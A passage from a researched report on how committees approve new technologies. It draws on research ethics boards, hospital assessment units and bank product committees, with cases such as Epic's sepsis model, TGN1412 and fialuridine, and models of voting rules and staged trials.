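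UBS wrote this account itself and had reason to blame faulty measurement rather than greed or weak management. But other evidence suggests that banks were poor judges of their own controls. Supervisors from seven countries asked 20 large financial firms to compare their risk management with published recommendations for the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). The firms generally reported full or partial compliance with most of the recommendations, but the supervisors found these answers too positive overall. They also criticised arrangements that favoured risk takers over independent risk managers in status and influence, which would make it harder for a controller to reject evidence from a profitable desk.

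### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis warning tool although almost no independent evidence about it had been published. They did have figures from Epic, the vendor, which reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83. This common measure of accuracy is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. It would be 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect tool.

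Andrew Wong and colleagues described their Michigan test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Over 38,455 hospital stays, the tool scored 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or two-thirds. It also raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis, so doctors had to look into many false alarms.

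Epic objected that a hospital needs to tune the tool before using it. Lowering the alert level would have caught more cases and caused more false alarms, but it would not have changed the score of 0.63, which covers every possible alert level. Different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins may explain part of the gap between the two sets of figures, which is another reason for a hospital to test a tool by its own definition.

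Another problem was that the tool's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the tool scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. The tool was good at recognising sepsis once doctors had begun to act on it, but almost useless before then, when a warning would have helped most.

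A hospital can find this kind of problem before it relies on a tool by running it in the background and comparing its alerts with what happens to patients. Epic later advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Sixty-five percent used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61 percent had used their own patients' data to test them for accuracy, and only 44 percent had used it to test them for bias. Richer hospitals and those that built their own models were more likely to test.

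The figures for 2024 are better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), from the federal health IT office, reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82 percent had evaluated it for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. The two analyses may not have counted evaluations in the same way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The hospitals also reported on themselves, as did the banks that the supervisors found too positive. A hospital could truthfully answer yes whether it had run one quick check or spent months on the evaluation.

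Even specialist assessment units are often vague about where their evidence comes from. The AdHopHTA researchers drew up a quality checklist and applied it to nine hospital assessment reports from different European countries. According to CORDIS, none of the reports met all 26 criteria, and scores ranged from 50 to 92 percent. Weak points included conflicts of interest and the quality of the information used. The work behind a report ranged from about three days to 14 weeks, and better information generally took longer to produce.

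### Checklists and new kinds of harm

People usually add an item to a checklist after something has gone wrong. The Common Rule requires informed consent largely because of the Tuskegee study, and librarians began searching old journals on behalf of review boards after Ellen Roche's death. Checklists therefore help committees catch harms that have happened before, but a new kind of harm has no item on the list, so a committee can answer every question correctly and still miss it.

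A long list can even make matters worse, because members who have worked through 26 questions may feel they have covered everything. At UBS, the standard measures left out a product's main danger and produced a reassuring number. If there had been no number, someone might have asked what would happen if house prices fell across the country.

A general question such as "Are the risks reasonable?" avoids part of this problem because it applies to any harm, including one that nobody has seen before. But board members seem to do what their list spells out. Lidz and colleagues found that boards often skipped comparing risks and benefits, the most general item on the list, and almost never skipped consent, which has the most detailed instructions.

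The best argument for checklists is that known harms are common and people forget things. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006) that the average rate of catheter infections in Michigan intensive care units using a checklist fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. Alex Haynes and colleagues found in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009) that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use a checklist, so other improvements may explain part of the change.

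The benefit also seems to depend on how people use the list. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) reports that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent after Ontario told its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists, a difference that could be chance. Hospitals can't easily make staff pay attention to the boxes they are required to tick. Lidz noticed something similar at research boards, where a checklist might have an entry for vulnerable groups but nobody would ask why a study excluded them.

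Lidz still recommends a checklist, kept by the chair, to make sure the board addresses each criterion before moving on. He would also let staff handle more routine matters such as privacy, under the board's supervision, so that members have more time for safety. This seems right, because a good checklist can free up time for open discussion of an unfamiliar proposal, so boards don't entirely have to choose between the two.

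Committees could use some of that time to find the claim the approval most depends on and have someone other than the applicant test it. In some industries, companies must set out the whole argument in writing as a "safety case". At Hopkins, the crucial claim was that 20 people had inhaled the drug safely. At UBS, it was that losses would stop at 4 percent, and at the hospitals that bought Epic's tool, it was the vendor's accuracy score. An outsider could have checked each claim for far less than the mistake cost.

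Such a check would not reveal a harm that nobody had thought of. Once people are using the technology, the first sign of such a harm may be small and easy to explain away, like the first volunteer's cough.

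## How members reach a decision and how consistent the decisions are

Once a file is complete, the members approve it, reject it or ask for changes. Researchers have watched American research boards make these decisions, and have compared what different boards decided about identical studies. Outsiders have seen much less of the meetings in banks and hospitals.

### A proposal's path through a meeting

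Most boards don't have time for every member to read every file closely, so they give each proposal to one or two primary reviewers. Under Mid Michigan College's *Policies & Procedures*, the college chooses these reviewers for their expertise, and they lead the discussion. The other members see only a summary unless they ask for the full documents. Florida State University's *IRB Meeting Conduct* also has primary reviewers lead the discussion.

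Boards often ask for changes instead of approving or refusing outright. At Florida State, the chair or another designated person can check minor changes, but substantive ones must go back to the full board. Voting stops if the meeting loses its quorum, which can happen when the only non-scientist leaves, even if more than half the members are still present.

Boards used to differ widely in how they reached decisions. The National Academies summarise a 1970s survey by Gray and colleagues, in which half the boards assigned proposals to individual members for close reading and half took formal votes. Two-thirds accepted a majority decision, while a quarter required unanimity. Overall, boards approved 44 percent of projects as submitted and changed or asked for more information about 50 percent. But 14 percent of the boards modified every study they saw, and 22 percent modified no more than a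 third.

### Who speaks

Most members say little in meetings. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that primary reviewers and chairs contributed substantially to board discussions, and other members did not, at eight of the 25 American academic medical centres with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Candilis and colleagues suggested that smaller boards might therefore work just as well. That may be right for routine studies, but a quiet member could still be valuable on the rare occasion when the reviewers have missed something, and a study of ordinary meetings would probably not show this.

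Community members, who are there to bring an outside view, rarely served as primary reviewers and were hesitant about the role, according to Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*. They spoke up more about studies they had not been assigned to review, mostly about what the consent form told people. They seemed to offer a non-scientist's reading of the plan more than the views of any community.

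Members may also keep quiet because someone else spoke first. WCG, a company that runs review boards, describes a "cascade effect" in *The Science of Meetings* (2022). It says that if an influential member opens by arguing forcefully for approval, a board tends to approve even when most members arrived planning to refuse. Experimenters have studied the effect by polling people before a meeting and then controlling who speaks first. WCG has seen a great many meetings, but its impression is weaker evidence than a count.

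Rank matters too. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* lists authority, along with expertise and personality, among the reasons a few members often dominate. In *From anonymity to “open doors”*, an interviewee describes a scientist, new to a board, who was "appalled" by a colleague's poorly thought-out plan. The scientist was unwilling to approach the colleague with suggestions outside the meeting, and the board "just kind of limped along with it".

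The sociologist Laura Stark explains the agreement more charitably: she thinks the members she studied really changed their minds. She followed three boards for a year and recorded most of their meetings. *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (Stark, 2012) reports that members often arrived with serious disagreements and then voted unanimously. The strongest dissent she saw in a vote was an abstention, she told Inside Higher Ed. Members supported their opinions with published facts, personal experience (such as a father who would not understand the form) or professional experience, which was usually the most persuasive.

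Both explanations can be true. It makes sense for members to defer to someone who knows the field. But when nobody has used a technology before, the most experienced member is relying on experience with something else, and the others may not realize this.

Written records show little of how members reach a decision. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), her book on the same research, Stark describes how the boards' documents present each board as a single actor evaluating a study. Minutes must give the number of votes for and against, but they record a vote of 10 to 0 the same way whether ten people reached the conclusion separately or nine followed the first speaker. One inexpensive remedy, which *Institutional Review Board Assessment* proposes, is to survey members regularly about whether they feel the board hears their views.

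### Deciding by comparison with past cases

Stark also found that members rarely worked from broad rules such as the Common Rule. Instead, they compared each new proposal with earlier ones their own board had handled, which she calls "local precedents". A board can therefore be consistent with its own past decisions but disagree with other boards. For example, two boards might receive the same plan to telephone patients at home. One board, which once dealt with an angry complaint about such a call, might ask for a letter to go out first. The other, which has approved a dozen similar studies without trouble, might approve the plan unchanged.

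Stark tested this by describing a hypothetical study to 18 boards. In the study, researchers would check whether companies treated job applicants with criminal records differently according to race. The boards' responses differed widely.

Boards mostly rely on members to remember their precedents. In the National Academies' workshop summary *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, Stark explains that a board whose members stay for years tends to become fixed in its habits and look for a narrow set of problems. When turnover is high, precedents are forgotten and the board is likely to decide similar cases differently over time.

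New methods cause particular trouble because a board may compare them with the wrong thing. *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* says that each board also has to work out on its own how to oversee a technology that nobody has studied before. Applicants can help choose the comparison, and Stark advises them to cite similar studies to show that theirs is not unprecedented. This is good advice for an honest researcher with an unfamiliar method, but it also lets a less careful one pick the most reassuring precedent.

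### Many boards, one study

A researcher who wanted to work at forty American hospitals used to need approval from the board at each one. This created a natural experiment, because dozens of boards judged the same plan.

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) gives the largest detailed example of committees treating the same study differently. Lee Green and colleagues wanted to run an observational study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs primary care clinics. One site exempted the study from review, although it did not qualify. Ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one refused it as too risky. Twenty-three sites demanded sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. Twelve asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of those insisted.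 The research team spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals alone.

In *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (2003), McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues compared how local review boards handled the same genetic study of cystic fibrosis. They surveyed 42 treatment centres, and 31 replied. The boards' ratings of the study's risk ranged from minimal to high. Seven boards used expedited review and 24 used full review. Fifteen required two or more consent forms, and at least one required four. Ten did not require the researchers to ask children for their own agreement, but the others did.

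Other studies also found that boards handle the same proposal differently. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, report that 12 of 14 boards gave a hospital improvement study expedited review and two took it to a full meeting. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* describes a study that planned to observe heart surgery at five hospitals to look for safety hazards. One board exempted the study, while another required full committee review and verbal consent from patients and staff. Approval took between six weeks and six months. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a survey of 68 hospitals that received the same study, in which approval took between one day and 303 days. Expedited reviews took a median of 30 days, five days longer than full ones.

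Many of the reports come from people who had waited for these approvals and had reason to be annoyed. The boards disagreed about procedure and paperwork much more than about whether the research could happen. Of Green's 43 sites, 42 allowed it in the end or at least did not refuse it as too dangerous. But most of the studies were fairly harmless, and almost any sensible board would allow a harmless study, so the results can't show whether the same boards would agree about a dangerous one.

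### How chairs classify identical risks

For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 chairs of boards that review research on children. They asked the chairs to classify the risk of procedures that researchers might perform on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. Under federal rules, a board may not approve a study that offers a child no prospect of direct benefit if the risk is more than "a minor increase over minimal risk", so choosing the highest category amounts to a refusal.

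| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography (a test of electrical activity in muscles) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| First test in children of a drug found safe in 500 adults | 5% | 23% | 65% |

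The remaining chairs did not know. Two chairs picked at random from those who gave an answer about the drug study would disagree 47 percent of the time about whether a board could approve it, close to the 50 percent expected if each had answered by tossing a coin.

That question gave an exact risk of death, so the chairs were not disagreeing about the facts. Shah and colleagues point out that a rush-hour car trip across town carries about the same 1 in 100,000 risk of death for a child. By the daily-life standard for minimal risk, the 59 percent were too strict. But the regulations give no standard for a "minor increase" and do not specify whose daily life counts. Chairs who said they relied on the federal definition tended to rate several procedures as riskier, and older chairs tended to rate several as less risky.

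The last two rows of the table matter most for new technology. If 500 adults take a drug without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, and children may react differently from adults. That limit is 600 times the stated risk of death in the other study, though the comparison is rough because serious harm includes more than death. Still, 59 percent of chairs put the study with the stated risk in the highest category, and only slightly more, 65 percent, put the drug study there. They seem to have treated a tiny known risk almost as severely as a much less certain one.

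People gave these answers individually by telephone, with no file to read and no colleagues to argue with. A full board might have corrected some of them. Discussion brings the views of a board's members closer together, but not closer to those of a board in another city.

### Local judgement

Defenders of local review reply that boards should sometimes reach different decisions. Eric Juengst, an ethicist at the University of North Carolina, argues in Relias Media's *NIH Policy on Review of Multicenter Studies* that sites recruit from populations with different economic conditions and different relationships with the institution. A payment of $200 might be a small thank-you in a rich suburb but hard to refuse in a poor town, and a local board is more likely to know how its own population would see it.

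Local knowledge could explain some of the differences over consent and recruitment. It can't explain why Green's sites demanded sections that did not apply to the study, or the answers in the telephone survey, which gave no location for its imaginary 11-year-old. *Ethics Outside the Box* argues that there is no evidence that boards bring in community values, since boards in the same area also reach widely different decisions. That seems too strong, because two neighbouring boards could both consider local conditions and still disagree. But local knowledge probably accounts for the smaller part of the variation.

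A better test would be to send many boards the same invented study, with the same invented town and patients, so that any disagreement would come from the boards. GAO has suggested such mock studies, along with audits by members of other boards, as possible ways to measure how well boards work, according to an HHS summary of a meeting on the subject.

### One board for many sites

American authorities have mostly dealt with the inconsistency by having fewer boards review each study. The revised Common Rule (eCFR, *Cooperative Research*) requires American institutions working on the same federally supported study to rely on a single board for the American part of it. NIH had already adopted a similar policy for research it funds. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed the same requirement for the drug and device studies the agency regulates. In February 2026,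 FDA studies were still covered by the older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cooperative research* (1981), under which institutions "may use joint review" or rely on another board but need not do so.

Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues explain in *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies* that supporters of using one review board for a multi-site study expect fewer delays and more consistent reviews, while critics worry about losing useful information from the sites. Sharing a board is also difficult in practice. At a workshop summarised by the National Academies, Pearl O'Rourke of Partners HealthCare in Boston described a network of about 25 medical centres that shared one board. The network needed 57 separate agreements because many centres had several sites of their own. After the shared board approved its first study, some people still wanted their own board to approve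 it too. O'Rourke thought shared review could be faster and perhaps better, but called requiring it for all multi-site research "unconscionable".

A single board ends the visible disagreement but does not necessarily improve the decision. If it is too lax, it exposes the patients at all 43 clinics, rather than at one as a lax local board would, and there is no stricter board to make anyone suspicious. But a single board also receives the reports of harm from every site, so it may notice a pattern that 43 separate boards would each see as one odd case.

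### Searchable precedents

Another approach is to keep local boards but let them look up earlier decisions. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes a "decision bank" at Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto, which files the hospital's past decisions by theme. Only people inside the institution can use it, whereas the University of Otago in New Zealand hosts a public archive. In the United States, Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, piloted ways of summarising decisions so that boards could reuse them. Holly Fernandez Lynch, one of the researchers, hopes that institutions will eventually share their summaries, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions*.

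In response to the objection that precedents would lock boards into past decisions, *Ethics Outside the Box* says that a board could still depart from a precedent if it explained why. Another objection is that the files contain confidential plans. Boards could remove the sensitive parts, wait until a study has finished, or publish only successful applications. Publishing only successful applications would be a mistake, because a board that could see fifty approvals and no refusals would naturally conclude that studies of this kind get approved.

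An archive of past decisions could greatly help the second board to review a new technology, though the first would have nothing to look up. It would be especially useful if it included the first board's doubts and what later happened to the subjects. Without that information, boards may just copy a bad decision more consistently.

### What outsiders have seen in banks and hospitals

Research boards are also hard to observe. Six boards turned Stark down before she found three that would let her record their meetings. When other researchers later approached 49 boards that review studies for many sites, only 20 agreed to take part in any way, and the four largest commercial boards all refused. The boards that agree to be studied may be better run, or at least more confident, than the rest.

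The evidence on hospital technology committees consists mainly of surveys, interviews and inquiries after something has gone wrong, such as the reconstruction of the meetings at Karolinska. Some of the closest direct evidence comes from committees that decide which new drugs doctors may prescribe. K. Neil Jenkings and Nick Barber studied the discussions of such committees in English hospitals for *What constitutes evidence in hospital new drug decision making?* (2004), and found that costs and local circumstances mattered as well as clinical trials. Even a good recording of a technology committee's meeting might not include the actual decision, because the chief executive usually makes it afterwards.

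Banks are even more private, and detailed observations of their new-product committees are hard to find, if any exist. Banks have little reason to let an outsider record discussions of products they have not launched yet. Anette Mikes (2009), in *Risk management and calculative cultures*, compared the risk departments of two large banks. Managers at one put great trust in their risk models, while managers at the other treated the numbers more as a starting point for judgement. This suggests that two banks with the same committee rules could handle the same proposal very differently, but Mikes studied risk departments as a whole, not votes on new products.

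### What the voting rule does to the errors

Researchers can work out how a voting rule should affect false approvals and false refusals without watching a meeting. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz did this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) and extended the analysis to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). In their model, proposals are either good or bad, and reviewers cannot be certain which. Each reviewer approves some fraction of the good proposals and a smaller fraction of the bad ones. The organisation's rule then combines the reviewers' verdicts.

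Suppose each reviewer passes 90 percent of sound proposals and 20 percent of unsound ones, and that reviewers make mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve, which Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, 81 percent of sound proposals pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 4 percent of unsound ones do (0.2 × 0.2). If either reviewer's approval is enough, which they call a polyarchy, a proposal fails only when both reject it, so 99 percent of sound proposals pass (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) and 36 percent of unsound ones do (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If at least two of three reviewers must approve, the chance of passing is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is the chance that one reviewer passes the proposal. That gives 97.2 percent for sound proposals and 10.4 percent for unsound ones.

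The last two columns of this table apply these rates to 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are sound and 100 are not.

| Rule | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | False refusals | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 90 | 20 |
| Two, both must agree | 81% | 4% | 171 | 4 |
| Two, either is enough | 99% | 36% | 9 | 36 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 25 | 10 |

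Compared with a single reviewer, two reviewers can reduce either mistaken approvals or mistaken rejections, but only by increasing the other. A majority vote among three reviewers reduces both but takes two more people's time.

Whether to require unanimity depends on how much harm each type of error does and what share of proposals are unsound. Compared with a majority vote of three, requiring both of two members to agree prevents about 6 false approvals but adds about 146 false refusals. It is the better rule only if a false approval does more than about 23 times as much harm as a false refusal. If half the proposals were unsound, this threshold would be about 2.5 times. A committee considering the first proposal of its kind knows neither the ratio of harms nor the share of unsound proposals, so it cannot use the model to choose a rule, only to see what someone would have to believe about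 them to prefer one.

Real organisations often combine these rules. A bank that needs a signature from every department is a hierarchy, and adding departments makes it stricter. Boards form a polyarchy when an applicant rejected by one can try another. If three boards each approve 20 percent of unsound studies, an unsound study has a 49 percent chance of being approved by at least one. GAO's investigators got one approval from three boards for their fake device, which is consistent with this pattern, although a single test is weak evidence.

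### When everyone makes the same mistake

Extra reviewers help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers read the same file and judge it the same way. The file looks fine for 20 percent of unsound proposals, so all three approve them, and it looks alarming for 10 percent of sound ones, so all three reject them. A majority vote then passes 90 percent of sound proposals and 20 percent of unsound ones, the same as a single reviewer would. The figures are also the same with two reviewers, whether approval requires both or just one.

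Adding members does not help if they all make the same mistakes. A committee of nine such members would pass 90 percent of sound proposals and 20 percent of unsound ones, the same as a single member, and its unanimous votes would make its decisions look much safer than they are. If the nine members erred independently, a majority vote would pass 99.9 percent of sound proposals and only 2 percent of unsound ones. Most committees are probably somewhere in between. If the members of a committee of three share their mistakes on half of the proposals and judge the other half independently, the committee passes 93.6 percent of sound proposals and 15.2 percent of unsound ones.

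The way research boards work makes their members more likely to make the same mistakes. Most members see a summary, one or two reviewers do most of the talking, and the evidence usually comes from the applicant, so a board of fifteen may make only one or two independent judgements. Similarly, UBS had many risk controllers, but they all relied on the same ratings and the same five years of prices.

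Committees can do better than the model predicts because members can talk to each other as well as vote. One person who knows a crucial fact can correct everyone else, and members can ask for changes that make an unsound proposal sound. Committees can also do worse than predicted. Sah and Stiglitz's basic calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally careful when there are more of them, but a busy member who knows that eight colleagues will also see the file may read it less closely.

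A committee can make its members' judgments more independent by asking each of them to write down a verdict and a reason before the meeting, and by having the most senior person speak last. The chair would then know how many members arrived with doubts. But these steps only reduce the members' influence on each other. Three people who each privately read the same four reassuring reports on hexamethonium could all still have approved the study, so at least one member needs evidence that came from neither the applicant nor the other members.

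## Conditional approval, monitoring and withdrawal

Even a well-run committee can lack the evidence it needs, because nobody can get that evidence without trying the technology. Many committees therefore give conditional approval, which limits the technology's scale, duration or use and makes further approval depend on the results. For example, a hospital might let two surgeons use a new device on 20 patients and ask for the results before anyone else uses it.

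### The value of being able to stop

Economists worked out the value of a limited start while studying wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that its owner could develop now or later. An owner who waits can still dam a valley later, but nobody can fully restore it once it is dammed. If people may learn more about what the untouched valley is worth, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out, even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

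The OECD calls this extra amount quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Buying equipment with only one use, such as a fishing boat, can also be an irreversible commitment. A hospital that leases a machine for six months therefore keeps an option that it would lose by buying one. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value from a later measure that economists use for investments. For a committee, quasi-option value is the value of what it learns from a trial, and the later measure also subtracts what the organisation gives up by waiting.

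Suppose that releasing a product to everyone gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not, and that the chance that it is unsafe is *p*. The expected value of a full release is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 9.1 percent.

Suppose the committee first allows a trial on 5 percent of users, which reveals 80 percent of unsafe products before the remaining users get them. A safe product still gains 10, if the delay doesn't reduce the gain. An unsafe one loses 5 when the trial reveals the problem and 100 when it doesn't, for an average loss of 24 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100). The plan's expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 24*p*, or 10 − 34*p*, which is positive when *p* is below about 29 percent.

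The trial helps a committee whose members can't agree on the probability of harm. If one member puts it at 2 percent and another at 20 percent, a full release is worth 7.8 to the first and −12 to the second. The trial is worth 9.3 to the first and 3.2 to the second, so both should vote for it.

The members do have to agree that the trial would reveal the harm, and the result depends heavily on how often it would.

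| Share of unsafe products the trial reveals | Value of a trial followed by release | Chance of harm below which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 110*p* | 9.1% |
| 50% | 10 − 62.5*p* | 16% |
| 80% | 10 − 34*p* | 29% |
| 95% | 10 − 19.75*p* | 51% |

A trial provides no information about harm that can't appear at small scale, and it can mislead the committee. A member who starts with a 20 percent estimate of the chance of harm and believes the trial reveals most problems will lower that estimate to about 5 percent after a clean result and vote for full release. If the trial could not have revealed the harm, the chance is still 20 percent and the release has an expected loss of 12. A committee should therefore ask which harms a trial could reveal before choosing the trial's size. The same applies to limited releases of AI models.

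A trial also delays the product's benefits. If the delay reduces the gain from a safe product from 10 to 9, the plan is worth 9 − 33*p*. That is still better than an immediate full release whenever *p* is above about 1.3 percent, but the delay explains why people don't usually run trials for trivial changes.

### The TGN1412 trial

Drug researchers have the most developed system of conditional approval. When they first test a drug on people, they usually give a low dose to a small group, then review the results before deciding whether to give the next group a higher dose. If they start at 1 milligram and double the dose each time, the seventh group gets 64 milligrams.

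In March 2006 this system failed badly at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat rheumatoid arthritis and a cancer of the immune system. The antibody activated T cells, a type of immune cell, without one of the signals they normally need. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The men got 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller, according to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010). Their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the chemicals that drive inflammation. All six men suffered multiple organ failure but survived after intensive care.

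The dose was tiny compared with what the monkeys had received, but a government expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, later estimated that it was enough to occupy about 90 percent of the drug's targets in the body. According to the review article *Beyond Body Weight*, tests on monkeys could not have given much warning at any dose, because the target is distributed differently on some human T cells.

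Staff left no proper interval between volunteers, and the first man was already ill when they infused the last. If they had waited a day after the first infusion, they would have harmed one man instead of six. They also had reason to watch for this reaction, because TeGenero's briefing document for the trial mentioned it and a few patients had reacted similarly to other antibodies.

British and German regulators had authorised the trial, and a local ethics committee had reviewed it. Grace Williams, who writes on medical ethics and law, argues that the committee needed better guidance and better access to independent scientific expertise. That is probably true, but the regulators had scientists of their own and still accepted the plan. The British regulator itself then investigated the disaster. Attarwala recounts that the regulator found gaps in medical records and emergency cover but no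 flaw in the trial procedures or the drug's manufacture. Medical journals called for an inquiry independent of the authorities that had approved the trial.

### The new rules for first doses

Duff's group made 22 recommendations, according to the news report *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that one was to give the first dose in similar trials to one person, then wait long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else.

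The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which revised a 2007 version, covers the starting dose, the steps after it and when to stop. Researchers used to set the starting dose by dividing the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals by a safety factor. They should now also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, and consider basing the starting dose on that when they are unsure whether the animal results apply. *Beyond Body Weight* describes this as mandatory for high-risk biological drugs, but the 2017 guideline leaves researchers some choice if they can justify it.

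The plan for a drug trial must set a maximum exposure and a maximum dose increase from one group to the next. At each new dose, one person should normally receive the drug first, alone or alongside one person on a placebo. Researchers must review each group's results before the next group starts. Dosing stops if a healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two members of the same group have severe but less dangerous reactions.

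The revision followed another disaster, in January 2016, when one volunteer died and five others went to hospital during a trial in Rennes, France, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*. The men were taking daily doses, and French health inspectors found that staff gave the other five their next dose the morning after the first man went to hospital. The trial used small groups and rising doses, but these precautions did not protect the volunteers when staff continued dosing after a warning.

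### Harm that appears too late

A trial can be too short to reveal a drug's harm, as happened with fialuridine. In the early 1990s, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health tested the drug against hepatitis B. They first treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and found no sign of liver damage. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of serious harm seemed to be at most about 7 percent.

The doctors then gave 15 patients a longer course. In the 13th week one patient suddenly developed liver failure, and the doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued. Seven of the 15 became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

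*Beyond Body Weight* attributes the harm to a difference between species that let the drug damage human cells in a way earlier animal tests could not show. But Attarwala describes a later experiment in which woodchucks with hepatitis B seemed to do well for eight weeks, but began to lose weight and show similar damage from about the 12th week. Longer tests in the right animal might therefore have given a warning.

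Fialuridine also shows that stopping a trial may not limit the loss. The worked example assumes that an unsafe product harms only the 5 percent who have used it so far, and that the harm ends when the committee withdraws it. But a slow poison keeps harming people after they stop taking it. An infection that spread from the trial's patients to others would be worse, because the harm would not be limited to that 5 percent.

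### Conditional approval in hospitals

Surgeons have no general equivalent of the drug regulator's stages. In *No surgical innovation without evaluation* (2009), Peter McCulloch and colleagues proposed a five-stage framework called IDEAL, after the first letters of the stages.

| Stage | Who has the operation | What surgeons should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | One or a few patients | Whether the operation is possible |
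| Development | Small numbers, with few surgeons | How they need to change the technique |
| Exploration | More patients, with more surgeons | Whether others can learn it, and how to measure the results |
| Assessment | Patients in a comparative trial, randomised if possible | Whether it beats the usual treatment |
| Long-term study | Patients in routine care | Whether rare or late harms appear |

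Surgeons change an operation as they learn, so a large trial at the start would test a version they soon abandon. Under the framework, they should therefore report every case, including failures, from the first patient on. That rule would have required the surgeons at Karolinska to publish how the first synthetic windpipe was performing before they could present the operation as a success.

IDEAL is advice, and surgeons can ignore it. A hospital committee can enforce it by approving one stage at a time. For instance, the committee could allow five operations and require the surgeon to come back to it with the results of all five.

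Even the last stage can reveal a problem late. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled an artificial hip after the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The registry had worked as intended, but by then about 93,000 people worldwide had the implant, which a recall could not remove.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, has long used a category called "only in research". A treatment in this category looks promising but lacks evidence, so NICE recommends it only for patients in a suitable study. The assessment unit at McGill has a similar category, "approved for evaluation", which allows temporary use in a restricted group of patients at the hospital's expense.

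Karl Claxton and colleagues (2012) analysed when NICE should use its "only in research" category. They pointed out that general approval can make the research impossible, because patients who can get a treatment from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial that might give them something else. But an "only in research" decision amounts to a refusal if nobody pays for a study. A committee that uses the category should name the study, the person running it and the date the results are due.

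### Limits and reviews in banks

Banks can restrict a new product by volume. In its 2017 guidance, the OCC tells them to set limits on the risk they will accept, compare results with the original projections and have a plan for leaving the business. A committee might let a desk sell up to $50 million of a new loan in six months and then check how many borrowers have missed payments and how many trades the settlement staff had to correct by hand.

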